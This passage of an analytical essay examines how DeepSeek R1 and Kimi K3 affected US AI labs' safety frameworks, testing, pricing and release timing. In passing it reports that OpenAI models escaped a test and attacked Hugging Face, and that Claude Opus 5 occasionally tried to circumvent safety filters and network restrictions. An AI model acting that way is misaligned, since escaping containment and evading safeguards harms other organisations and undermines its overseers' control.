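Soon after R1's release, OpenAI said that DeepSeek might have trained on the outputs of its models. This suggested that R1 was cheap partly because OpenAI had already paid for some of the work. Anthropic made its accusation about fraudulent accounts in February 2026. In September, three American security agencies, the NSA, CISA and FBI, made the most direct charge about R1. They stated in *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026) that DeepSeek had run organised campaigns since at least 2024 to train R1 and V3. On 30 September OpenAI accused Moonshot of distillation, as Ruberry (2026) reported in *OpenAI accuses top Chinese lab of distilling models*. IBTimes UK's *DeepSeek and Moonshot AI Accused of Copying GPT-6 Astra Capabilities* gives the details.

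| Date | Accuser | Accused | Claim |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| January 2025 | OpenAI | DeepSeek | May have trained on OpenAI models' outputs |
| February 2026 | Anthropic | DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, MiniMax | Over 24,000 accounts and 16 million exchanges with Claude |
| September 2026 | NSA, CISA and FBI | Those three, Alibaba, StepFun and Z.AI | Billions of tokens from American models since at least late 2024 |
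| 30 September 2026 | OpenAI | People linked to Moonshot AI | A campaign since July to extract hidden reasoning, with related activity by over 15,000 users |

To show that copying explains R1, the accusers would need to establish that somebody collected the outputs in bulk, that this person was working for DeepSeek, that DeepSeek trained on the outputs, and that R1 would have been noticeably worse without them. The agencies assert the first three. IBTimes UK notes that nobody has independently published server logs, account records or training data to support the latest accusations, which concern GPT-6 Astra, and the same seems to be true of the accusations about R1. Similar answers from two models don't prove deliberate copying, because V3's training data included web pages full of text that OpenAI's models had written.

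If DeepSeek copied OpenAI's outputs, they probably helped with some parts of R1 more than others. They had no obvious use in the reinforcement learning that produced R1-Zero, because a program checked the answers. They could have helped more with V3, which learned from a huge body of text, or with the readable examples that DeepSeek added for R1. To copy o1's hidden reasoning, DeepSeek would have needed a way to extract it, and the agencies list such extraction among the tactics Chinese companies use.

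The reported volumes also leave some doubt about the effect of copying. If each of the 16 million exchanges Anthropic reported contained 2,000 tokens, the three companies collected 32 billion tokens in total, about 3% of Dwarkesh Patel's guess of a trillion. Exchanges in long coding tasks can be much larger, but the reported volumes don't show that copying can replace a developer's own research.

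China has rejected the charges and threatened "countermeasures" if the United States uses them to contain Chinese AI, according to Tom's Hardware's *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks* (2026). Moonshot has denied building its models this way. Tom's Hardware also notes that American companies trained their own models on pirated books and scraped articles, and relays a report that Thinking Machines, an American start-up, used Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 to generate early training data for a model. These points bear on whether the accusers are consistent, not on whether DeepSeek copied anything.

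If the accusations of copying are true, it is harder than it looks for an established developer to keep its safety policies unchanged, because every improvement it sells also helps the new competitor catch up. It can protect itself by making its models harder to copy. Anthropic says that its new safeguards cut the data taken by copiers by 90% to 99%, and that it often banned accounts within two hours of a campaign's start. IBTimes UK, citing anonymous sources, reported that the Chinese companies then turned to OpenAI, which had looser defences. Account bans also don't stop copiers from buying records of other people's conversations with a model.

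### OpenAI's clause on less careful rivals

OpenAI published the second version of its safety policy, the *Preparedness Framework* (2025), on 15 April 2025, 85 days after R1's release and four days after the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had shortened its safety tests. The policy covers severe harm, which it defines as the death or grave injury of thousands of people or economic damage in the hundreds of billions of dollars. It tracks three kinds of ability that could lead to such harm: biological and chemical, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. In each, a model reaches the High level if it significantly increases an existing danger, for instance by helping a novice make a known biological weapon, and the Critical level if it creates a new kind of danger. OpenAI may not release a High model until its safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk, and a Critical model needs safeguards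 even during development.

The new clause, headed "Marginal risk", allows an exception. It would work like this:

1. Another developer builds or releases a High or Critical model without safeguards comparable to OpenAI's.
2. OpenAI rigorously confirms that this has happened.
3. OpenAI judges that requiring weaker safeguards of its own models, in that area only, would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm.
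4. OpenAI publicly acknowledges the change.
5. OpenAI keeps its safeguards more protective than the other developer's and shares information to support this claim.

OpenAI's reason is that a rival's unsafe model could greatly increase the risk to the world, which would limit how much OpenAI's own safeguards can achieve. For example, a filter on ChatGPT does little to stop a criminal who can download an equally capable model without one.

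R1 could not have triggered the clause. It was roughly level with o1, and OpenAI wrote in the same document that even its own most advanced models, without any safeguards, couldn't yet pose severe risks in areas such as biology and cybersecurity. The document refers to a growing number of developers and to "continual frontier AI proliferation" but doesn't mention DeepSeek. There is no direct evidence that R1 influenced the clause, but it may have, since new developers of open-weight models are the most likely to release a dangerous model whose safeguards can be removed.

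Whether OpenAI meets the condition on overall risk depends on how good its model is compared with the rival's. Suppose 100 people want to use AI to carry out an attack, and a rival's unprotected model gives each a 2% chance of success, so we should expect two successful attacks. If OpenAI weakens the safeguards on a model that is no better, the number stays at two, but if its model doubles their chances, the number rises to four. An incumbent's newest model is usually better than an entrant's, so an honest assessment would often rule out the exception. Weaker safeguards also add to the risk when the two models are equally capable, because some people can use ChatGPT but can't set up a downloaded model.

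Anyone can train the safeguards out of an open-weight model, so a company required to stay more protective than a rival such as DeepSeek could still cut most of its own protections. But the requirement prevents the undercutting in Armstrong and colleagues' model, because a company that follows it can never be the least careful one.

*OpenAI updated its safety framework* (Goldman and Kahn, 2025) quotes critics of the change. Max Tegmark, president of the Future of Life Institute, said that "the race to the bottom is speeding up". Gary Marcus, a longtime critic of OpenAI, thought the company was signalling that nothing it said about safety was "carved in stone", and that competitive pressure governed its decisions. Both were responding to one sentence in OpenAI's announcement, *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025). The next sentence lists the conditions, so the sentence they criticized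 is narrower than their criticism suggests. Marcus is still right that the company can change its policy when it likes, and that it judges for itself whether it has met the conditions.

OpenAI can also take rivals into account in a less visible way. The Safety Advisory Group, a committee of OpenAI staff, recommends whether a model's safeguards are sufficient, and the company's leaders decide. In its recommendation, the group considers the "baseline risk" from other developers' dangerous models and the safeguards on them. OpenAI promises to publish its reasoning for major releases, but the framework doesn't require the special announcement that it requires for the exception. If a rival releases a dangerous model with weak safeguards, OpenAI's own safeguards could therefore look sufficient without anyone invoking the exception.

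### What the new policy did to testing

The clause covers safeguards, such as refusals and monitoring, and does not allow OpenAI to spend less time testing a model's abilities. Using it properly would add work, because OpenAI would also have to test the rival's model. That would be hard to finish in the few days between a rival's launch and a quick response.

Other parts of the framework affect testing more. Every model it covers must go through automated tests of dangerous abilities, which OpenAI calls scalable evaluations. OpenAI uses "deep dives", such as probing by experts or laboratory studies, when its Safety Advisory Group wants more evidence. It will work with outside evaluators if it decides that a model needs deeper testing and such testing is "available and feasible". OpenAI says it emphasises automation because new reasoning methods had sped up its releases. Goldman and Kahn report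 that Adler was happy overall to see an update but criticised the framework for no longer requiring tests of models with extra training. The framework now gives the release of a model's weights as an example of when such training is appropriate. Since April 2025, a week of mostly automated testing has therefore been much easier to reconcile with OpenAI's written policy.

The framework also makes it easier to launch a cheap model quickly. If OpenAI shrinks or adapts a model it has already judged to be below the High level, the new version ordinarily needs no additional safety measures, unless OpenAI has reason to believe it is significantly more capable. This is sensible, since a smaller copy rarely has dangerous abilities that the original lacked. It also lets an incumbent answer an entrant with a low-priced fighting brand and skip much of the safety work a new flagship model would need.

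OpenAI relied on a similar distinction that same week, when it released GPT-4.1 without a safety report because it did not consider the model to be a frontier model. Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy & Technology, an American non-profit, told Fortune that companies had used technical definitions of "frontier" as an excuse not to publish evaluations of powerful models. The blog post *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* objects that the framework isn't "much of a commitment", partly because it gives almost no detail about the evaluations, which matter a great deal.

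### Anthropic, Google and the pauses of 2026

In February 2026 Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. OpenAI had kept its rule and added an exception that it must announce. A company that removes the rule has no exception to announce, so outsiders may not learn when competition leads it to go ahead. Google DeepMind (2025) updated its framework in September 2025 to define more sharply the dangerous abilities that call for its strictest measures and to explain more fully how it decides whether a risk is acceptable. In April 2026 it added a new set of capability levels to track in certain areas. Neither change loosens a requirement because of what a rival does.

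OpenAI doesn't appear to have announced any use of its exception, which the framework would require it to do. In 2026 it mostly strengthened its safeguards instead. The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training* reports that in August, after OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face, the company paused some training, strengthened its monitoring and began rewriting the framework. In *Path to Astra*, published on 1 September, OpenAI declared GPT-6 Astra its first Critical model and said that this required stronger safeguards. OpenAI had said in the framework that it expected to update the document before any model reached that level, but the announcement still linked to the April 2025 version. In this case the written policy fell behind because OpenAI's own models improved quickly.

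By November OpenAI was also holding back GPT-6.1 Astra. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) acknowledges that the company's new requirements slow releases. These requirements include safety cases, which are structured arguments that a model is safe enough for a particular use, and stronger evidence during training that the model behaves as intended. Anthropic no longer had its written pledge to pause, but in November it delayed the first stage of training its next models by six weeks, so companies can evidently pause without such a pledge. Both companies paused as they grew more worried about what their own systems might do, so the pauses don't show how either would respond to a careless new competitor with a comparable model.

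Laws may come to limit such exceptions. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which the company wrote to meet Californian and European requirements, covers much smaller disasters, starting at more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage from one incident. Its release rule requires OpenAI to add protections or withhold a model if the remaining risk is above an acceptable level. The rule makes no exception for a rival's conduct, but OpenAI decides what level is acceptable.

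At the start of December 2026, Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, proposed shared standards for the whole industry, according to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026). Companies would have to show that they had adequate safeguards before their models passed an agreed level of capability, so that more careful companies would not lose out. OpenAI said it had paused its own training despite the competitive disadvantage, without knowing whether other developers had comparable standards. This also makes the 2025 exception hard to apply, because OpenAI can hardly confirm that a rival is less careful if it doesn't know the rival's standards.

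The proposed measure of capability has a similar weakness. OpenAI favours combining perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts the next piece of a text, with other tests. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, concedes that perplexity values are hard to compare between companies and don't capture gains from step-by-step reasoning, the skill that made R1 competitive. The proposal also leaves open who would enforce the standards and how they would bind a company like DeepSeek.

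## The response to Kimi K3 in July 2026

Shared standards like those OpenAI proposed in December 2026 would be hardest to keep when a developer outside the agreement surprises the established ones, as Moonshot AI had done that July. Moonshot, a Beijing start-up, released Kimi K3 on 16 July, eighteen months after DeepSeek released R1. American developers again launched new models and cut prices within about two weeks. But OpenAI was also about to pause some of its training, because its agents had just attacked another company.

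### How K3 differed from R1

K3 scored 57 on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, which combines tests of reasoning, coding and knowledge. The Decoder's *Kimi's open model K3 nears GPT-5.6 Sol and Fable 5* lists scores of 60 for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, 59 for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and 56 for Claude Opus 4.8. In blind comparisons on Arena, developers preferred K3 to every leading American model for building the visible part of a website, according to Axios' *China's open-weight Kimi model stuns AI world with frontier-level results*. K3 was therefore roughly as close to the best American models as R1 had been, but its price advantage was much smaller.

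| | DeepSeek R1 | Kimi K3 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Release | 20 January 2025 | 16 July 2026 |
| Parameters | 671 billion | 2.8 trillion |
| Price per million tokens read and written | $0.55 / $2.19 | $3 / $15 |
| Close American rival | o1-preview, $15 / $60 | GPT-5.6 Sol, $5 / $30 |
| Rival's output price as a multiple | 27 | 2 |

O'Brien (2026), in *A Chinese Pink Floyd fan is giving Claude and Chat their own*, reports that Bank of America's analysts called K3's price the highest yet for a Chinese model. Some commentators still treated K3 as another R1. Brown (2026), in *Your AI spend just got slashed*, told South African investors that they could now get 90% of the ability at 5% of the cost. His estimate assumed that K3 cost about $0.50 per million tokens, far below Moonshot's list price.

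Even the twofold gap with Sol overstates the saving, because K3 uses a lot of tokens. Taboga reports that it wrote about 130 million output tokens to complete the Artificial Analysis tests, while the median model wrote 63 million. At $15 per million, those tokens alone cost $1,950. His figures for the whole set of tests are:

| Model | Output price per million tokens | Cost of the full set | Output tokens per second |
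| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Fable 5 | $50 | $5,631 | 73 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | $25 | $3,753 | 58 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | $30 | $3,443 | 69 |
| Kimi K3 | $15 | $2,437 | 33 |
| GLM-5.2 (Zhipu AI) | $4.40 | $712 | 177 |
| Grok 4.5 (xAI) | $6 | $640 | 52 |

K3 was 29% cheaper than Sol to run on these tests but less than half as fast. According to The Decoder, though, K3 cost about the same per task as Sol.

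K3 shrank the American lead sooner than the incumbents had expected. Gordon (2026) writes in *Markets may have just experienced their second DeepSeek shock* that many observers, including Amodei, had thought a Chinese model this good was another six months away. In April, the US government's testers had estimated that DeepSeek's newest model was about eight months behind the American frontier, according to Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead*. In Armstrong and colleagues' race model, a lead that shrinks this quickly gives the leaders a reason to take more risk, regardless of the entrant's price.

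### Whose shares fell

The largest stock losses after K3 were among Moonshot's Chinese rivals, whereas in January 2025 they had been among chipmakers. Taboga finds that Zhipu AI (also known as Z.ai) lost 35.1% of its value between the market close on 15 July and the close on 17 July, while MiniMax lost 17.1% and Nvidia lost 4.6%. Zhipu fell by another 19.6% on the next trading day, according to TMTPost's *Kimi K3发布后，最慌的不是英伟达*.

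Taboga's explanation is that investors learned nothing new from K3 about the cost of building AI, only that there was one more credible supplier at an existing price. That was worst for companies that sold similar models and little else, such as Zhipu, whose GLM-5.2 had been the best open-weight model until K3 arrived. Alibaba, Tencent and Xiaomi also build open-weight models but have other large businesses, and their shares moved by −0.7%, −1.3% and +3.9% respectively.

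The evidence on American developers is mixed. Futures linked to Anthropic and OpenAI, which trade thinly on cryptocurrency exchanges, fell by 1.8% and 5.0%. Alphabet's shares fell by 6.5% and Meta's by 5.2%, both more than Nvidia's. Gordon adds that SoftBank, which investors often use as a stand-in for OpenAI, fell by 9% on the Friday. But a sell-off in chip shares had begun before K3, companies were reporting their earnings, and the war between the United States and Iran had flared up again. Taboga doesn't try to separate K3's effect from these other influences. The much larger falls at Zhipu and MiniMax are harder to attribute to general news.

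If investors read K3 correctly, it most threatened established developers outside the United States. OpenAI and Anthropic could then have responded slowly without much risk.

### Claude Opus 5, eight days later

Anthropic released Claude Opus 5 on 24 July. *Claude Debuts Another Opus* reports that it scored 61 on the Artificial Analysis index, ahead of both K3 and Fable 5. Taboga's account compares K3 with "Claude Opus 4.5", but this looks like a slip, because his own charts and The Decoder's scores use Opus 4.8, the model that Opus 5 replaced.

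Anthropic had announced no release date before K3, so leaks are the best available evidence of its original plan. Valletta Software's *Claude Opus 5 Next Week?* reports that an unannounced Anthropic model called "Claude Honeycomb EAP" appeared in the model list of Cursor, a coding tool, on 8 July, eight days before K3, and disappeared within hours. The listing described a context window (the amount of text the model can take in at once) of a million tokens, an "extra high" effort setting, and a fallback to Opus 4.8 for sensitive requests.

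Jessie (2026) reviewed the rumours in *Is Claude Opus 5 Coming?* on 15 July, the day before K3's release, and thought it plausible but unproven that Honeycomb was Opus 5. The Opus 5 that Anthropic launched has a million-token context window, a setting called "xhigh" and a fallback to Opus 4.8 for requests that its filters flag, so Honeycomb was very probably the same model.

Jessie also listed the launch dates people were guessing: 19 July, late July and early August. She gave all of them very low confidence, and her company, which resells access to AI models, gains from interest in new ones. Still, these guesses were made before K3 could have affected them, and the actual launch date, 24 July, falls within their range. K3 brought the launch forward by two weeks if Anthropic had been aiming for 7 August, but it may have changed nothing if the target was late July.

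Anthropic's own documents also suggest that Opus 5 was nearly ready. Its training data run to May 2026, according to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), so Anthropic was training it until at least then. The card is more than 190 pages long and covers hacking, biological weapons, deception and many other subjects. Anthropic ran most of the tests itself. Its staff had also been using the model and monitoring it. In fewer than 0.01% of the responses they monitored, Opus 5 tried to get around safety filters or network restrictions or, more rarely, to reach a service without permission. Little of this work could have started after 16 July.

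The tests by the UK's AI Security Institute are a possible exception. The institute had eight days or fewer with two earlier Opus models, and a test period that short could have fitted between the releases of K3 and Opus 5. The dates therefore don't rule out that outside testers were still working when K3 came out, and that any rush would have affected mainly them.

Anthropic also had a reason to release Opus 5 that had nothing to do with Moonshot. Fortune's *Anthropic debuts Claude Opus 5* (2026) reports that business customers had complained that Fable 5 used too many tokens and ran up large bills. Fable 5 had also been off the market from 12 to 30 June while Anthropic strengthened its security. Opus 5 comes close to Fable 5 at half the price, which addresses both the complaints and the lost sales. The release is good support for the view that incumbents respond with models they have already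 built and mostly tested, but it is poor evidence that K3 prompted the response.

### What a second-best model lets a developer skip

Opus 5 needed less testing than a new flagship would have. Anthropic says it may skip slow investigations for models that don't push the frontier. These include uplift trials, which measure how much a model helps people carry out a dangerous task. It judged Opus 5 to be no more capable overall than Fable 5. Skipping such trials is reasonable if the stronger model has been through them. OpenAI's framework treats cheaper versions of existing models similarly, so both companies can respond fastest to a new competitor by releasing a model slightly less capable than their best.

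Anthropic also loosened the filters that block hacking requests, which it expected to trigger about 85% less often on Opus 5 than on Fable 5, according to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 5*. Every user may now ask Opus 5 to look for weaknesses in source code, though Anthropic still blocks requests to write attacks. Anthropic says it made the change because Opus 5 finds weaknesses almost as well as Mythos 5, its strongest model for hacking, but is far worse at exploiting them. On a narrow range of tasks, the filters are stricter than those on Opus 4.8.

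Fewer refusals make a model easier to sell, so competition may well have influenced this decision. K3 probably did not influence it, since Anthropic would have had to redesign and test the filters in eight days.

### Price cuts in July and August

The GPT-5.6 models themselves weren't a response to K3. OpenAI gave a small group of partners access on 26 June and said general release would follow "in the coming weeks" (statement reproduced in Willison, 2026). General release came about a week before K3, and the price cuts came afterwards. The table shows the main cuts, with prices per million tokens read and written, from OpenAI's notice and Huxiu's *中国AI涨价美国降价* (2026).

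| Date | Model | Old price | New price |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 30 July | GPT-5.6 Luna | $1 / $6 | $0.20 / $1.20 |
| 30 July | GPT-5.6 Terra | $2.50 / $15 | $2 / $12 |
| 13 August | Gemini Flash (3.7 replaces the previous version) | $1.50 / $7.50 | $0.75 / $3.75, until January 2027 |
| 21 August | GPT-5.6 Sol | $5 / $30 | $4 / $20, for three months |

OpenAI cut Luna's price by 80% three weeks after putting it on sale. Axios notes that such cuts often come months after a launch. OpenAI's *Advancing the price-performance frontier with GPT‑5.6* (2026) credits efficiency and doesn't mention Moonshot. OpenAI's engineers, with Sol's help, had cut the cost of serving the model by 20% and made token generation over 15% more efficient. If the two gains are separate, together they reduce costs by about 30%. That is well short of 80%, so either Luna had benefited from other improvements, or OpenAI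 had launched it with a wide margin and then gave up much of it.

OpenAI now has to sell five times as many Luna tokens to earn the same revenue as before. Demirer and colleagues' estimate of how use responds to price suggests that use would rise by roughly that much, so OpenAI would serve five times the volume for about the same revenue. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, seems content with this. Axios' *DeepSeek's new bargain model accelerates AI's race to zero* quotes him as saying that OpenAI will have so much usage that it doesn't need very high margins to pay for training. Sarah Friar, its finance chief, made the same case in OpenAI's *Building abundant intelligence* (2026), describing lower prices, wider use and more investment as a cycle.

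OpenAI probably didn't cut Luna's price in response to K3, because Luna was already much cheaper than K3. At $6 for output, Luna competed with models such as GLM-5.2 at $4.40 and DeepSeek's V4 at $0.87. On the day K3 came out, Axios reported that DeepSeek was expected to release another model soon. DeepSeek released V4 Flash, at about $0.28, on 31 July, the day after OpenAI's cut. OpenAI may have been reacting to a release it expected, much as the airlines that Goolsbee and Syverson studied reacted to rivals they expected.

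The August cut to Sol, whose price OpenAI had left unchanged in July, looks more like a response to K3. At the new prices, running the Artificial Analysis tests on Sol would cost between $2,300 and $2,750, depending on how much of the bill is for output, compared with $2,437 on K3. OpenAI had roughly matched K3's cost per task five weeks after K3. Huxiu reports that OpenAI again cited efficiency, while most commentators pointed to competition from Chinese models and among American companies. The cut lasts only three months, which fits a response to a competitor better than a permanent fall in costs.

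Meanwhile, Chinese prices rose. K3's output price was more than 3.5 times its predecessor's, and DeepSeek warned customers of a large price increase. In 2025, DeepSeek's price had been so low that incumbents could hardly have matched it profitably. In 2026, Chinese and incumbent prices were converging, and incumbents could afford to match their Chinese competitors.

All of these cuts except Google's applied to models already on sale, so they required no new model and gave no one a reason to shorten a test. Google did release new models. Axios counts three Gemini Flash models in July, and Taboga singles out Gemini 3.6 Flash for its speed and efficiency. Without a release date that Google had set before 16 July, the timing of those launches shows very little about whether Google sped them up.

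### Anthropic's prices

At the end of July, Axios called Anthropic the "clearest holdout" from the price war. Anthropic hadn't cut Fable 5's price, and it launched Opus 5 at the same price as Opus 4.8, $5 per million input tokens and $25 per million output tokens. If serving a million output tokens cost Anthropic $5, it would make $20 at its current price and $10 at K3's price of $15. Matching K3 would then earn more only if more than half of Anthropic's customers would otherwise leave.

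Large numbers of customers could not have switched to K3 quickly. Moonshot paused new subscriptions three days after the launch, according to Big Technology's *Everything You Need to Know About Kimi K3*. Large companies could in principle run K3 themselves once Moonshot released the weights, which it promised for 27 July. But Moonshot recommends a cluster of at least 64 high-end chips, and the weights alone take up about 1.4 terabytes, according to R&D World's *China’s Kimi K3 comes close to Fable benchmarks*. This made running K3 practical only for hosting companies and very large customers.

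Anthropic did make a concession on the price of Claude Sonnet 5, its mid-range model. It had planned to raise the price by 50% on 1 September, from $2 and $10 to $3 and $15, which would have matched K3's price exactly. In August it cancelled the increase and made the launch price permanent. According to Huxiu, Anthropic explained that companies building on Sonnet 5 needed predictable costs. That may be true, but Sonnet 5 would also have been hard to sell at the same price as K3, which scored above Opus 4.8.

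Opus 5 was also in effect a price cut. Customers who had been paying for Fable 5 could get something close to it for half as much, though Anthropic's list prices didn't change. Keeping prices the same while improving the product makes financial sense for a developer holding course. It also requires having a better model to release, so it eases the pressure on margins but pushes the developer to release models sooner.

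### Faster products and slower training

Brown recounts that Sol and a more powerful unreleased model broke out of a test and attacked Hugging Face in the same week that K3 came out. In August, OpenAI paused training and cut Sol's price, so it was selling Sol harder while holding back work on later models.

Pausing training and cutting prices are compatible because they concern different models. A model sold in August finished training months earlier. A pause in August delays models that customers would not have seen until later in the year, and cutting the price of an old model takes no training. Pausing may even help a company cut prices, because it frees chips to serve customers, though OpenAI hasn't given this as a reason for its cuts.

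Safety staff are harder to divide, because the people who investigate why agents escaped from a test are often the people who would otherwise be testing the next release. If a company still launches products on schedule during an investigation, it has to make up their time somehow, and outsiders can't tell how from the launch dates.

A pause leaves a company's products unaffected only while it has finished models to release. By November, the pause had affected GPT-6.1 Astra. When Anthropic delayed its own next training run that month, Amodei considered what the company would lose relative to other American developers, although K3 had been on sale for four months.

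After the lead had shrunk and a serious competitor had joined, the leaders became more cautious about their strongest models, at least for a while. The race model would predict the opposite. The leaders seem to have been frightened by their own systems before releasing them, a possibility the model leaves out. K3 may still have put pressure on safety, because nobody knows how long OpenAI or Anthropic would have paused without it.

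### K3 as an argument against slowing down

The day after K3's launch, Axios wrote that tougher safety rules could slow American developers just as China sped up, while looser oversight could lead to the release of dangerous abilities. Ethan Mollick, a professor at Wharton, suggested that K3 and other open-weight models might make the government question whether to delay OpenAI's and Anthropic's releases by reviewing their models first. OpenAI had already limited its June preview of GPT-5.6 to a few partners at the government's request.

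The companies were quieter. OpenAI did not mention K3 in either of its explanations of its July price cuts, nor did Anthropic in its announcement of Opus 5, so neither cited it there as a reason to test less. After R1, by contrast, OpenAI's Kevin Weil had talked to reporters about the need for the United States to win the race. Eight weeks after K3, Amodei publicly called for slower gains in capability. However, a company would not complain about safety rules in a product announcement, and executives may have told officials something different in private. Raffi Krikorian, Mozilla's technology chief, told Axios that the heads of American AI companies would have little reason to lobby against open-weight models unless they saw them as a serious threat.

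On 24 July, the day Anthropic released Opus 5, Nvidia and many other American technology companies published an open letter called *Open Weights and American AI Leadership*. Taboga says that most American AI developers signed it. The letter warned that blanket bans on Chinese models would cut Western companies off from cheap AI, reduce the pressure on American suppliers to improve, and slow the spread of the technology. Nvidia sells chips to anyone who runs an open model, and OpenAI and Google publish open-weight models of their own, so the signatories also had commercial reasons to oppose bans. Still, a ban would have been the simplest way for incumbents to escape competition from K3, and most of them publicly opposed it. By August, Congress had not passed a narrower bill that would have barred only federal agencies from using Chinese AI.

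The letter's case for open weights is hard to reconcile with the safety policies of some of the companies likely to compete with K3. As a precaution, Anthropic assumes that its models since Sonnet 4.6 could help people with basic scientific training make known chemical or biological weapons, and it guards them with filters and account checks. The tests on which K3 equalled Opus 4.8 didn't measure this ability. If K3 equals Opus 4.8 in this ability too, anyone with enough chips can run such a model without the filters. OpenAI's exception for less careful rivals describes this situation.
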